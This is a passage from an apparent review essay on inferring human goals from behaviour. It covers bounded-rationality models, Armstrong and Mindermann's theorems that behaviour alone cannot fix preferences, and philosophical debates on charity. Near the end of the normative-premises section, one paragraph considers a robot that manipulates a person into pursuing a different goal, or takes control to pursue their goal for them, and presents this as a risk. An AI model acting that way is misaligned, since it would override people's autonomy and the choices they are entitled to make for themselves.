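and d + h is about 0.15. Fruit might be better by 0.15 with no bias, or by 5 with a bias of −4.85. The person prefers fruit in both cases, which is the opposite of what the Boltzmann model infers from the same record. However, the robot cannot tell how strong the preference is without a separate measurement of the bias.

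### How far ahead people plan

People may also fail to get what they want because they stop planning too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives the example of a person in a maze who chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the orange star is just as close but the route is harder to work out, and the person settles for the blue one. The Boltzmann model cannot explain this change because it does not account for how hard a good action is to find.

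Jacob and colleagues model how much planning someone does before acting as a hidden number, the inference budget. The observer estimates this budget along with the person's goals. Planning again for every possible budget would take too long, so the researchers use anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A program that plans 20 steps ahead has already found the answers for all the smaller budgets.

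The tests of the model used simulated routes through mazes, descriptions of colours, and chess. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours for a listener to pick out. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will understand or choose the words. The data came from 46,994 rounds in 948 games between people. For chess, the budget is the number of positions that a search program examines, and the program had to predict the moves of human players. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted the next move in the mazes and in chess, and how often it correctly identified the colour the speaker meant.

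| Task | Inferred budget | Rival model | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze routes | 44% | 20% | 5% |
| Colours, players grouped by skill | 84.0% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | 82.7% | 83.5% | 83.3% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | 44.2% | 43.8% | 42.1% |

The competing model is a Boltzmann model except in chess, where it adjusts how widely the program searches. The large improvement in the mazes was with simulated agents that planned the way the proposed model assumes. With real people, the improvements were tiny, and in one case the proposed model did worse than one with no planning.

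The inferred budgets barely improve the predictions, but their patterns suggest that they measure something real about how people think. In chess, the budgets were higher for stronger players, for people facing stronger opponents and for games with more time per move. In the colour game, the model inferred that the weakest players used words literally, while the stronger ones sometimes considered how a listener would understand them. A noise parameter in the colour game showed no such clear pattern.

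In the mazes, the model recovered the budgets of the five simulated agents almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues attribute its remaining errors to mistakes about the rewards. The goals were harder to infer than the budgets, even with the right theory of the agents' limits. This difficulty did not arise in chess, because the researchers could assume that everyone wanted to win.

### People who know that they forget

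Imperfect memory can make sensible behaviour look aimless. Someone who has lost their phone might search several unlikely places because they misremember where they last had it. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model people who forget things but plan as well as they can with what they remember.

In their simulation, an agent can look into a room to see an object and must then walk to the end of a corridor and turn towards a matching object. At each step, each of its memories of the object disappears with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 11 forgetting rates, so that each agent would learn to allow for its own memory. An agent that never forgot looked once and went straight to the right place. With a forgetting rate of 40 per cent, the agent looked for longer, and with a rate of 70 per cent it sometimes turned back to check. An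 agent that forgot everything immediately guessed without looking.

The observer's program estimates the forgetting rate from behaviour by keeping many hypotheses about how forgetful the agent is and what it currently remembers. After each action, it gives more weight to the hypotheses under which that action was likely. Rates of 40 and 60 per cent looked much the same at first, but after 100 steps the average error was less than one percentage point.

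Zhu and colleagues also trained an assistant that could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the agent of what it had seen, or take a larger penalty to tell it what to do. The assistant rarely intervened when the agent had a good memory. It gave more reminders to moderately forgetful agents and usually told the most forgetful ones what to do, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. A household robot could remind a moderately forgetful person about the fruit, but put the fruit on the table for someone who would forget the reminder.

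These agents were simulated too. The observer knew the layout, the goal and the kind of forgetting, and only had to find the rate of forgetting. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their memory model is probably too simple for real people.

### Knowing the limits in advance

An observer who wants to infer goals in this way must know the person's mental limits and the environments the person has adapted to. In the studies above, the researchers supplied most of this information. Banerjee and colleagues gave their program the goals, and Zhu and colleagues gave theirs the form of the memory limit. In the colour game, the program inferred what real speakers meant, but it had learned from thousands of rounds in which the researchers knew what the speaker meant.

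One reply is to measure a person's limits in tasks where the goal is known. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people spoke in response to a tone and pressed a button in response to a picture. They earned more money for being quick but lost points if they responded in the wrong order. The best strategy is to leave a small gap between the responses, and the ideal gap depends on how much a person's timing varies. Researchers can estimate how long each participant's mental processes take and calculate the best gap for that person. Because the payments fix the goal, any remaining uncertainty is about the person's limits.

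A robot could do something similar by watching the person follow a recipe, then using what it learned about their memory to interpret their choice of dessert. This would work only if the person's limits were the same in both situations. Reaction times might carry over fairly well, but the amount of thought people give to a decision probably wouldn't. In Lieder and Griffiths' formula, the cost of thinking depends on what else the person could be doing, and so on their other goals. The robot would therefore have to know some of the person's goals before it could work out their limits, which it needs in order to infer the rest of their goals.

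### Minds adapted to another environment

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a different problem. The way people choose may have evolved to help them survive and have children in an ancestral environment. Their behaviour could then be optimal for reproduction without being optimal for anything they want. For example, a strong liking for sugar was presumably useful when food was scarce. A robot that treated this liking as part of a well-designed program might correctly explain why a person takes cake, but wrongly conclude that eating it serves their goals.

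Supporters of the approach accept much of this. Lieder writes that researchers can usually find some environment in which a human rule of thumb is resource-rational, but that this environment may differ from the one people live in now. He thinks this mismatch could cause many systematic errors. Lewis and colleagues allow a theory's utility function to represent either biological fitness or the goals of a particular task. Psychologists can use either to explain behaviour. But a robot built to help someone needs information about what that person wants, which even a successful explanation in terms of fitness doesn't provide.

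People also adapt during their own lives. In three experiments that Lieder reports, people learned to think more when they had been thinking too little, to think less when they had been thinking too much, and to choose strategies that suited the task. So it is more reasonable to treat someone's behaviour as adapted to their present environment when they get quick feedback, as in a familiar computer game. It is less reasonable when they eat cake, which tastes good immediately but may affect their health only decades later.

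The philosopher Matteo Colombo (2020) makes a related objection. He finds resource-rational analysis convincing as a method for studying the mind but rejects it as a standard of how people ought to think. A robot could therefore use the method to predict what someone will choose without assuming that a resource-rational choice is always right for them.

### Whether any behaviour could count as optimal

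With enough freedom to choose the limits, a researcher could make almost any behaviour look optimal. This is a concern with Lieder and Griffiths' method, in which researchers revise their assumptions about the mind when a prediction fails. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) say openly that they treat a failed prediction as a reason to change the theory of the limits, and that the assumption of optimality is "maintained (but not tested)". Lewis and colleagues also note that when a theory fits, a different machine or set of environments might have fitted too.

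They reply that the theory still restricts what a researcher can say. Once the machine, the environments and the utility function are fixed, the researcher must derive the best program without looking at the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Independent measurements of the limits restrict the theory further. Several researchers had explained poor decisions as the best possible use of noisy signals in the brain, but Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2012 argument by Jeffrey Beck and colleagues that the noise measured in neurons is too small to account for people's errors. Beck and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on systematically biased approximations.

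The approach has also led to new predictions that proved correct. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best way to choose between gambles when the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others. The search produced a rule that researchers had not described before, in which a person looks only at what each gamble pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first one that pays enough. In a later experiment, people often used this rule in those conditions.

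Researchers have also found that people fall short of the standard. In a planning task that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible balance between good decisions and time spent, and their mental steps matched the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple visual judgements, people gather more information than they should before deciding. A robot that assumed people use their limited resources perfectly would therefore still misread some choices, and it would need a model of the errors that the limits don't explain.

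In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success, usually by paying for it. If people did badly, the researchers could ask what had prevented them from doing better. The robot in the kitchen has to infer the person's goal as well as their limits. When the person does something unexpected, the robot can revise its estimate of either, and the assumption that the person is doing their best gives it no reason to prefer one revision to the other.

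## The view that behaviour cannot reveal goals without value judgements

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it is impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a surprising choice reveals an unexpected goal or a mistake. In their view, the robot also needs a normative assumption, a premise about which goals are reasonable or which choices are mistakes, and it cannot learn this premise by watching. Without one, seeing a person choose cake on seven evenings and fruit on three is no evidence that the person prefers cake, and watching for a lifetime would not change this.

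The theorems are short and hard to dispute. The disagreement is about how much the robot would have to assume and whether it could get those assumptions from the people around it.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already has full knowledge of how the world works and what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. The robot models the person as a pair (p, R), where p is a planner and R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. A pair is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person follows.

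Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives.

This works because a planner can be any rule, including one that ignores what the person wants. The observed policy therefore rules out no reward functions. It rules out planners that could never produce this behaviour, but every other planner can be paired with at least one reward function that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be. Even a perfectly rational person's choices leave some ambiguity about rewards, but an observer can remove most of it by watching that person in enough different environments. Here the ambiguity remains even though π already covers every situation.

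A robot that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of damage. Let ρ be the policy the robot follows, and let Reg(ρ, R) be its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for R. Then, whatever ρ is,

max_R Reg(ρ, R) ≥ ½ × max_{ρ′, R} Reg(ρ′, R)

Under some reward function, the robot's policy falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved it in 2017 for a machine whose reward signal might be corrupt. The bound holds because reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies. Suppose the robot's policy falls short of the best by x under the reward function with the largest gap, G, between the best and worst policies. It then beats the worst by G − x, so with the signs reversed it falls short of the best by G − x. Since x and G −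 x add up to G, at least one of them must be at least half of G.

Suppose the food the person wants tonight is worth 1 to them and the other is worth −1. If the robot serves cake and they wanted fruit, they lose 2 compared with getting fruit, which is the most they could lose. If it tosses a coin, they lose 1 on average whichever food they wanted, and no other way of choosing guarantees a smaller average loss.

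*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* contains a similar result about systems that learn about a person from an archive of their past. The 2026 paper considers two worlds that would produce the same archive, although the person prefers a different action in each. A procedure that uses only the archive behaves identically in both worlds, so its chances of being right in the two add up to at most 1, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper notes that this result depends on the archives being identical and doesn't make preferences impossible to learn. Both results concern the worst case. A robot with good reason to think that people usually take what they like would expect to do much better, but that reason would be an assumption about the planner.

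### Three unhelpful explanations of the same choices

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The main contribution of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is an argument that this doesn't work for inferring goals from behaviour.

Suppose the seven evenings of cake were all weekdays, the three evenings of fruit were all Sundays, and the person always keeps to this pattern. One reasonable explanation is that they prefer fruit but give in to cake when tired from work. Another is that they like cake on weekdays and fruit on Sundays. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit the pattern equally well.

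| Planner | Reward on weekdays | Reward on Sundays | How a robot would serve these goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces the observed pattern | Cake 0, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit 0 | It could do anything, since nothing matters to the person |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cake 1, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit 1 | Serve exactly what the person already takes |
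| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Cake −1, fruit 0 | Cake 0, fruit −1 | Serve fruit on weekdays and cake on Sundays |

The planner that ignores rewards contains the whole pattern. With the greedy planner, the pattern is in the reward function, which gives a point for whatever the person did. The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed, and the two reversals cancel out.

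*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* uses the same construction as the greedy pair to show that any agent maximises some utility function, namely one that gives 1 to each action the agent takes. In this small example, the greedy pair happens to match one of the reasonable explanations. Applied to a whole human life, the greedy pair would imply that the person wanted every slip, accident and broken resolution.

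### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a very short program can print them, whereas a million digits from coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the digits could print them.

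Any compatible pair already contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program for the pair therefore becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction, and no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. In the other direction, a few lines of code turn a program for the policy into a degenerate pair. For the planner that ignores rewards, they amount to "set all rewards to zero and run the policy". Writing K for complexity and (p_π, 0) for this pair,

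K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is the length of the extra code. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. If the shortest program for everything a person would ever do ran to a billion bits, the degenerate pairs might be a few hundred bits longer than the simplest explanation.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its opposite. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

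−p(−R) = p(R) = π

and the pair (−p, −R) fits the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R). It is also about as simple, because it needs only two extra minus signs. Take the person who prefers fruit but gives in to cake after work. Their opposite prefers cake but generally aims for what they like least. On Sundays they succeed and eat fruit, and on weekdays they are too tired and end up with the cake. The story is absurd, but its program is hardly any longer. A robot that believed it would work towards the opposite of what the person wanted.

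Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty for slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Nor does it exclude the other two degenerate pairs if the planner can read the code that calculates the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring both to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a person who ignores rewards on some days and is greedy on others.

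### What remains unproved

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol "0" stands for the tired fruit-lover and every other pair takes millions of characters to write. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign or wrapping a policy in a planner add little code. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but we have only intuition to judge how little is enough, and what makes a language reasonable in general has long been an open question.

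The proofs also leave open whether the explanation that people would find reasonable is among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, and give three arguments. One is that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of numerical detail. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of this bias would have to specify how strong it is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

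They also argue that people draw the line between goals and errors in different places. A 1984 study by Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about which choice was rational in a puzzle involving gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the same behaviour allows several dividing lines, choosing one takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behaviour and have not found one.

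The argument from detail is the weakest, because human behaviour is also extremely complex, and the conjecture is about whether a reasonable explanation adds much to that complexity. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour worked by simulating their desires and biases, the reasonable explanation would be among the simplest. A long unsuccessful search doesn't prove much either, since the laws of physics also took a long time to find. Disagreement between people is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much extra information it takes to choose an explanation. Even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable explanation would only be as simple as the degenerate ones and its own opposite, so the robot would still need something other than simplicity to choose between them.

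### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without any theorems. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine only has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants". He calls this the easy problem because it leaves out all the practical obstacles, and he considers it wide open.

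His reason is that accuracy, the usual standard for a model, is the wrong standard here. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces everything they do, including their mistakes. This is enough for a machine that has to match a human expert, but one that has to do better needs a model of human error to work out which parts of the expert's behaviour to keep and which to discard. The machine can't learn such a model by improving its predictions, because a good way of separating goals from errors can predict exactly the same behaviour as a bad one.

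Christiano doubts that writing the model by hand would be easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is designed to achieve doesn't help, since the most likely answer is reproductive success. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined.

Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, and the success of inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps supports this. He is concerned about tasks like designing a city or running a company, where the consequences spread much further. He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour without solving the problem, and Centaur is a fair example. His argument doesn't depend on any measure of simplicity, so doubts about the conjecture don't affect it. But it shows only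 that nobody knows how to solve the problem, which is weaker than showing that behaviour cannot contain the answer.

### Why people agree about each other's goals

One objection is that people constantly infer each other's goals and mostly agree. The theorems apply to people as well as robots, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. If so, a machine might acquire these assumptions from people, or programmers might write them in.

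Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests that these value judgements come from the way people understand others, which is by using their own minds as a model. He thinks that human goals evolved together with human expectations about how people with those goals behave. In his view, the claim that someone wants fruit is an interpretation that feels like a plain fact for this reason, and it is simple only for a creature that already has a human mind. A superintelligent machine could predict and manipulate people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational, and Armstrong says this conclusion would not be wrong.

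Armstrong was replying to a reader, Veedrac, who thought the proof might be about notation more than about people. Veedrac argued that reversing two signs in a formula adds almost no complexity, but a physical creature that competently pursues good outcomes might still be simpler than one that incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong answered that the physical facts don't determine which of these the creature is. For example, one version of a chess program might pick the move with the highest score, while another reverses all the scores and picks the lowest. The two versions could produce exactly the same electrical activity if they ran on computers that store minus signs in opposite ways.

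Programmers who rely on their own judgement also use these shared assumptions, often without noticing. Suppose a company wants to remove clickbait, meaning posts that people click on but don't want to see. Its staff label some examples, train a program on them and correct its errors. Each label is a judgement about what readers want rather than what they do. This may work well because the staff and the readers are human. It also passes people's errors on to the program, such as their tendency to overestimate how rational others are.

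*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes the idea that human values are too complex to infer. People can predict what someone they barely know would think of an outcome that person has never considered. According to the paper, this is possible because values support one another. For example, anyone can tell that most people would oppose certain global catastrophes, even though nobody has ever had to choose whether to allow them, because they would destroy so much else that people care about. A robot that knew a few of a person's values could therefore infer many more, which could greatly reduce how much it has to observe. The inference still depends on the assumptions that people's values fit together rationally and that their actions reveal some of them.

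### Assuming a little competence

A weak premise about planners might be enough. *Finding goals in the world model* proposes combining simplicity with the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want, much as Shah and colleagues assumed near-optimality when they tried to learn the planner. The proposal scores each possible goal by how hard it would be to do as well by luck:

g = −log₂(chance that a random policy does at least as well as the person)

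A goal becomes more probable the higher its score and the shorter its description. The two-day example has only four policies, because the person can take either food on weekdays and either food on Sundays. If all four are equally likely, the scores are as follows.

| What the person might want | Policies that do at least as well as theirs | Score, g |
|---|---|---|
| Cake on weekdays, fruit on Sundays | 1 of 4 | 2 |
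| Cake every day | 2 of 4 | 1 |
| Fruit every day | 3 of 4 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Fruit on weekdays, cake on Sundays | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The assumption counts against the explanations that the person wants nothing or that they always get the opposite of what they want. With only two kinds of day, the robot might still conclude that the person wants nothing, because that goal is so quick to describe. With hundreds of situations, a competent person would score far higher, while a person who wanted nothing would still score zero.

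But the premise favours some reasonable explanations over others. "Cake every day" and "fruit every day" are equally simple, so the robot would always favour cake, even for someone who wants fruit but gives in to temptation. The choice between "cake every day" and "cake on weekdays, fruit on Sundays" depends on how much weight the designers give to competence compared with simplicity. If the weights are equal, the robot treats the fruit as a slip whenever "cake every day" is more than one bit shorter to describe, and if competence counts double, the difference has to be more than two bits. The proposal includes finding the best weights by experimenting on simpler agents, but someone would have to decide which of those agents make mistakes the way people do.

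### Premises about regret and emotion

Armstrong has suggested several more specific premises. In *Normative assumptions: regret*, he defines a normative assumption as anything that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. Since no observation could distinguish between them, he regards the assumption as part of the definition of what the person wants. It can't be true or false in the ordinary way, and people can only ask whether they accept the definition it gives.

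His main example is that people's expressions of regret reveal their goals. Someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, says they are happy if it is the sword and says they are unhappy if it is the phone. Let α be how much more they value the sword, and β how much they like saying "I'm happy" in general. Let γ and δ be how much more they like saying it after getting the sword and the phone respectively. If the person is rational, their behaviour shows that

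β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0

but it shows nothing about α, because they might simply enjoy making those remarks. The premise that stated regret is accurate adds α ≥ 0, meaning that they like the sword at least as much as the phone.

Even then, the person might be anti-rational. They might want the sword, intend to lie about it and fail. To test this, the robot could watch whether they also try to get the sword. If their efforts and remarks agree over many trials, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. Simplicity therefore becomes useful once the robot has a starting premise. In the kitchen, if a person often ate cake and then wished they had eaten fruit, the robot would have some reason to think they preferred fruit.

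However, people are sometimes polite about presents they dislike, and some regret whatever they choose. Armstrong suggests asking them which regrets are genuine, but the robot would then have to assume their answers are accurate. He also warns that a robot with only this premise might try to minimise regret and neglect everything else.

In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, Armstrong imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment to examine how people decide that something is a bias. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high random number. In the second, they offer more after the seller compliments them than after an insult. In the third, the compliment or insult and their response are also broadcast to the world. The behaviour is similar each time, but Armstrong calls it a bias in the first version, perfectly rational in the third, and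 somewhere in between in the second. He concludes that judgements of rationality depend mainly on what people think should matter. By that standard, eating fruit only on Sundays is a normal preference, but eating it only after hearing an even number would look like an error.

He therefore proposes that designers first teach a machine to recognise the emotions and personal stories that people consider important, then let it use these to interpret what people say about their values. He admits that different people and cultures would do this differently.

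Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's head. They imagine Alice, a poker player with a very strong hand, who can lose only if Bob holds two particular cards. Bob has been playing with great confidence, but Alice stays in the game. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand from the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging it from his confidence. These goals are exact opposites in this hand. If someone could read the program in Alice's brain and see which estimate it used, they could tell what she wanted. But her neurons have no labels, so they would first have to know which part of her brain represented the odds and which represented Bob's confidence.

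Armstrong's later research agenda combines many such premises. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* explains that the agenda starts from small preferences, such as liking one thing more than another in a particular context. It then sorts these into levels, with people's preferences about their own preferences at the higher levels, and combines them into a single utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, people supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI does most of the inference.

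One difficulty is that the premises may agree only in familiar circumstances. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme situations a person's choices, statements and regrets might all conflict, and the methods would not show which to follow. By 2022, Armstrong was working on how a machine should extend any concept to circumstances unlike those it learned the concept in, as he explained in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*.

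### Recent attempts to choose the premises openly

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) recommends agreeing on some rules of rationality before a system goes into use. Its main example is transitivity: someone who prefers cake to fruit and fruit to yoghurt should prefer cake to yoghurt. People often break this rule while fully agreeing with it. A program that asks about preferences can therefore infer the third comparison from the first two instead of asking about it. Transitivity is a modest premise that most people would accept, but it wouldn't settle what someone wants, because reversing a transitive ranking produces another transitive ranking.

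Even modest premises can be controversial, such as the assumption in most models that a person either prefers one option or likes both equally. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) allows for options that a person cannot compare. For example, cake might be better for pleasure and fruit for health, with no common scale for comparing pleasure with health. Someone who has to choose anyway may go by mood, and take cake on seven evenings out of ten. A robot using the Boltzmann model would infer that the person mildly prefers cake and chooses rather unreliably, even though the person has no preference between the two and has made no mistakes.

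Another approach is to change how people express their preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems on people's judgements, also needs a model of how those judgements arise from what people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tests whether designers can influence people to express preferences as the model assumes. A designer who managed this could rely on a less accurate theory of ordinary human choice, but would still have to decide which model people should follow.

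Influence becomes dangerous if it changes what people pursue as well as how they answer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can make a person pursue a different goal. The robot is nearly sure that the person's original goal is the real one, but thinks there is a small chance that the new behaviour would also reflect what they want. If the new goal is very easy to achieve and does little harm to the old one, the robot can expect to gain by making the change. If the person makes mistakes, the robot has a simpler reason to interfere, because it could take control and pursue their original goal without errors. The pair (p, R) does not represent a person's right to make up their own mind, so designers who wanted the robot to respect that right would have to add it as a further premise.

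## Whether having goals requires being rational

In Armstrong and Mindermann's view, a robot's designers have to supply the premise that people mostly act on their goals. Some philosophers think this premise is already part of what "want" means, because someone who never did anything sensible to get fruit would not count as wanting it. Economists reached a similar position by defining preferences as consistent patterns of choice. If either group is right, the designers could take some rationality for granted in anyone who has goals.

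### Interpreting a stranger

The American philosopher Donald Davidson came to this question through language. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he imagines someone trying to understand speakers of a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speakers accept as true, and when. But whether a person accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what the person believes. If a speaker accepts a sentence when it isn't raining, either the sentence doesn't mean "It is raining" or the speaker wrongly believes that it is. The robot has a similar problem, because a person's behaviour depends on both their goals and how they choose.

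Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that speakers' beliefs are mostly consistent with each other and mostly true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls these two parts coherence and correspondence. The interpreter can then work out what the speakers' sentences mean, and go back to identify particular errors. Avramides (2025) emphasises in *Charity Goes Deep* that Davidson did not regard the principle as optional. He thought that a mistake makes sense only against a background of true beliefs. Someone can be wrong about whether there is fruit behind the bread bin only if they know roughly what fruit and bread bins are.

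To work out what a person wants, Davidson drew on a method that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had devised in the 1920s for measuring desires and beliefs together. Suppose a person prefers cake to fruit and is offered two bets. One gives them cake if a coin lands heads and fruit if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If they don't mind which bet they get, they must think heads and tails are equally likely. An interpreter can then use the coin to measure how much they want other things. If they like yoghurt exactly as much as a coin toss between cake and fruit, they value yoghurt halfway between cake and fruit. The method works only if the person's choices are consistent, so an interpreter who uses it has to assume that much rationality.

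Davidson still allowed for temptation. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970), he argues that a person can judge one action better, all things considered, and intentionally do another. On this account, someone who takes cake on seven evenings has a reason every time (it tastes good) but may have a better reason to take fruit.

Daniel Dennett extended the idea from speakers to anything whose behaviour people might want to predict, using a method that *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) calls the intentional stance. The observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. The observer first assumes perfect rationality and "revises downward as circumstances dictate". For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being reliably predictable in this way. Someone could correctly predict that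 a lectern will stay put because it "wants" to, but the lectern doesn't qualify because everyone already knew that it would stay put. In the kitchen, Dennett's observer would first suppose that the person takes cake because they like it, and would need a special explanation before concluding that they wanted something bad for them.

### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stephen Stich objected that people readily understand each other as irrational. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011, first published in 1981) describes a boy at a lemonade stand who gives Stich two cents too little in change. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, we look for missing information or unexpected goals before we question someone's rationality, but Stich's first thought is that the boy is not yet good at mental arithmetic. Nobody finds it hard to understand another of his characters, Smith, who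 knows that one taste of chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but wants a chocolate bar at the checkout so much that he buys it and eats it.

Stich sees two ways for Dennett to respond. Dennett could insist that only ideally rational agents have beliefs and desires, but then it would make no sense to say that someone has miscalculated their bank balance, and psychologists could not describe the reasoning errors they study. Or he could start from an ideal agent and add particular defects of memory or reasoning. Stich prefers the second response, but thinks that the ideal is unnecessary and that people measure others against themselves instead.

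Two of his examples support this. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to notice that his data imply a risk of explosion, because the theorem he needed was not proved until six months after the accident. Otto has memorised an instruction to evacuate the building if a red light flashes. He sees the light but says it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. Both fall short of perfect logic, but only Otto is baffling, because we cannot imagine making his mistake. By this standard, the robot's owner is easy to understand, since most people have eaten cake when they thought they shouldn't.

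Replying in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett agrees that the boy has made a mistake, but doubts that anyone can say exactly what the boy believed when he made it. When a customer points out the error, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over two more cents. We expect this because we assume he thought the change was right, did not want to cheat anyone and can do the subtraction. But someone who held all of these beliefs and applied them properly would have given the right change. Dennett concludes that no description in terms of beliefs and desires fits the boy at exactly the point where he goes wrong. He also denies that being rational means believing everything that follows logically from one's beliefs.

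Stich's account is closer to how people talk about mistakes. But calling the boy's error a slip in arithmetic already assumes that he understands coins and means to give the right change, so Stich also relies on the boy being mostly sensible. Stich's account would also be hard for a robot to use. People can judge others by comparison with themselves because their minds are similar, but a robot would first have to learn which mistakes come naturally to humans.

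### What charity rules out

Philosophers often use "charity" for several different requirements. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore separate four: that a creature's beliefs are mostly true, that they are mostly coherent, that it believes whatever follows from them, and that it mostly desires what would be good for it. Only the last, which they call the probity principle, is directly about goals.

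A person can be mostly rational and still make many mistakes. Dennett guesses that fewer than ten per cent of a person's beliefs fall outside his basic rule, which is to credit people with the relevant truths they have had a chance to learn. Suppose the same limit applied to mistaken choices, and that the person makes 50 small choices a day. Seven mistaken desserts in ten days would be 1.4 per cent of 500 choices. The robot could therefore be as charitable as Dennett asks and still not know whether the cake was a mistake.

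Charity is more useful against the strangest explanations of a person's behaviour. It rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed account, in which the person always aims for what they want least, because that person would fail at almost everything they did. But it doesn't rule out their greedy account, in which the person wanted to do everything they did, because that person is perfectly rational. To rule that out, the robot also needs something like the probity principle.

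However, charity assumes, without proof, that the reversed account is wrong. Someone who always took the bet they liked least would be indifferent between the same bets as someone who always took the one they liked most. In both cases, an observer using Ramsey's method would infer the same probabilities and place yoghurt halfway between cake and fruit, but could not tell which end of the scale was the top without assuming that people choose what they prefer.

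Alternatively, interpreters may not need a special rule about rationality, because ordinary scientific standards are enough. A chapter in *Content and Consciousness Revisited*, edited by Muñoz-Suárez and De Brigard (2015), argues that we usually describe people as rational because such descriptions predict more. If all we know about someone is that they are irrational, we can't predict what they will do next. This is a good reason to avoid vague claims of irrationality, but it doesn't rule out the reversed account, which is specific and predicts just as well as the original.

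Fodor and Lepore also question how much anyone can learn from a definition. If beliefs must by definition be mostly true, people might turn out to have "shmeliefs" instead, which work just like beliefs but need not be mostly true. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, draw a related distinction between the claim that people ought to hold their beliefs rationally and the claim that anyone with beliefs must in fact do so. Similarly, someone who wants fruit may have a reason to take it but still not act on that reason.

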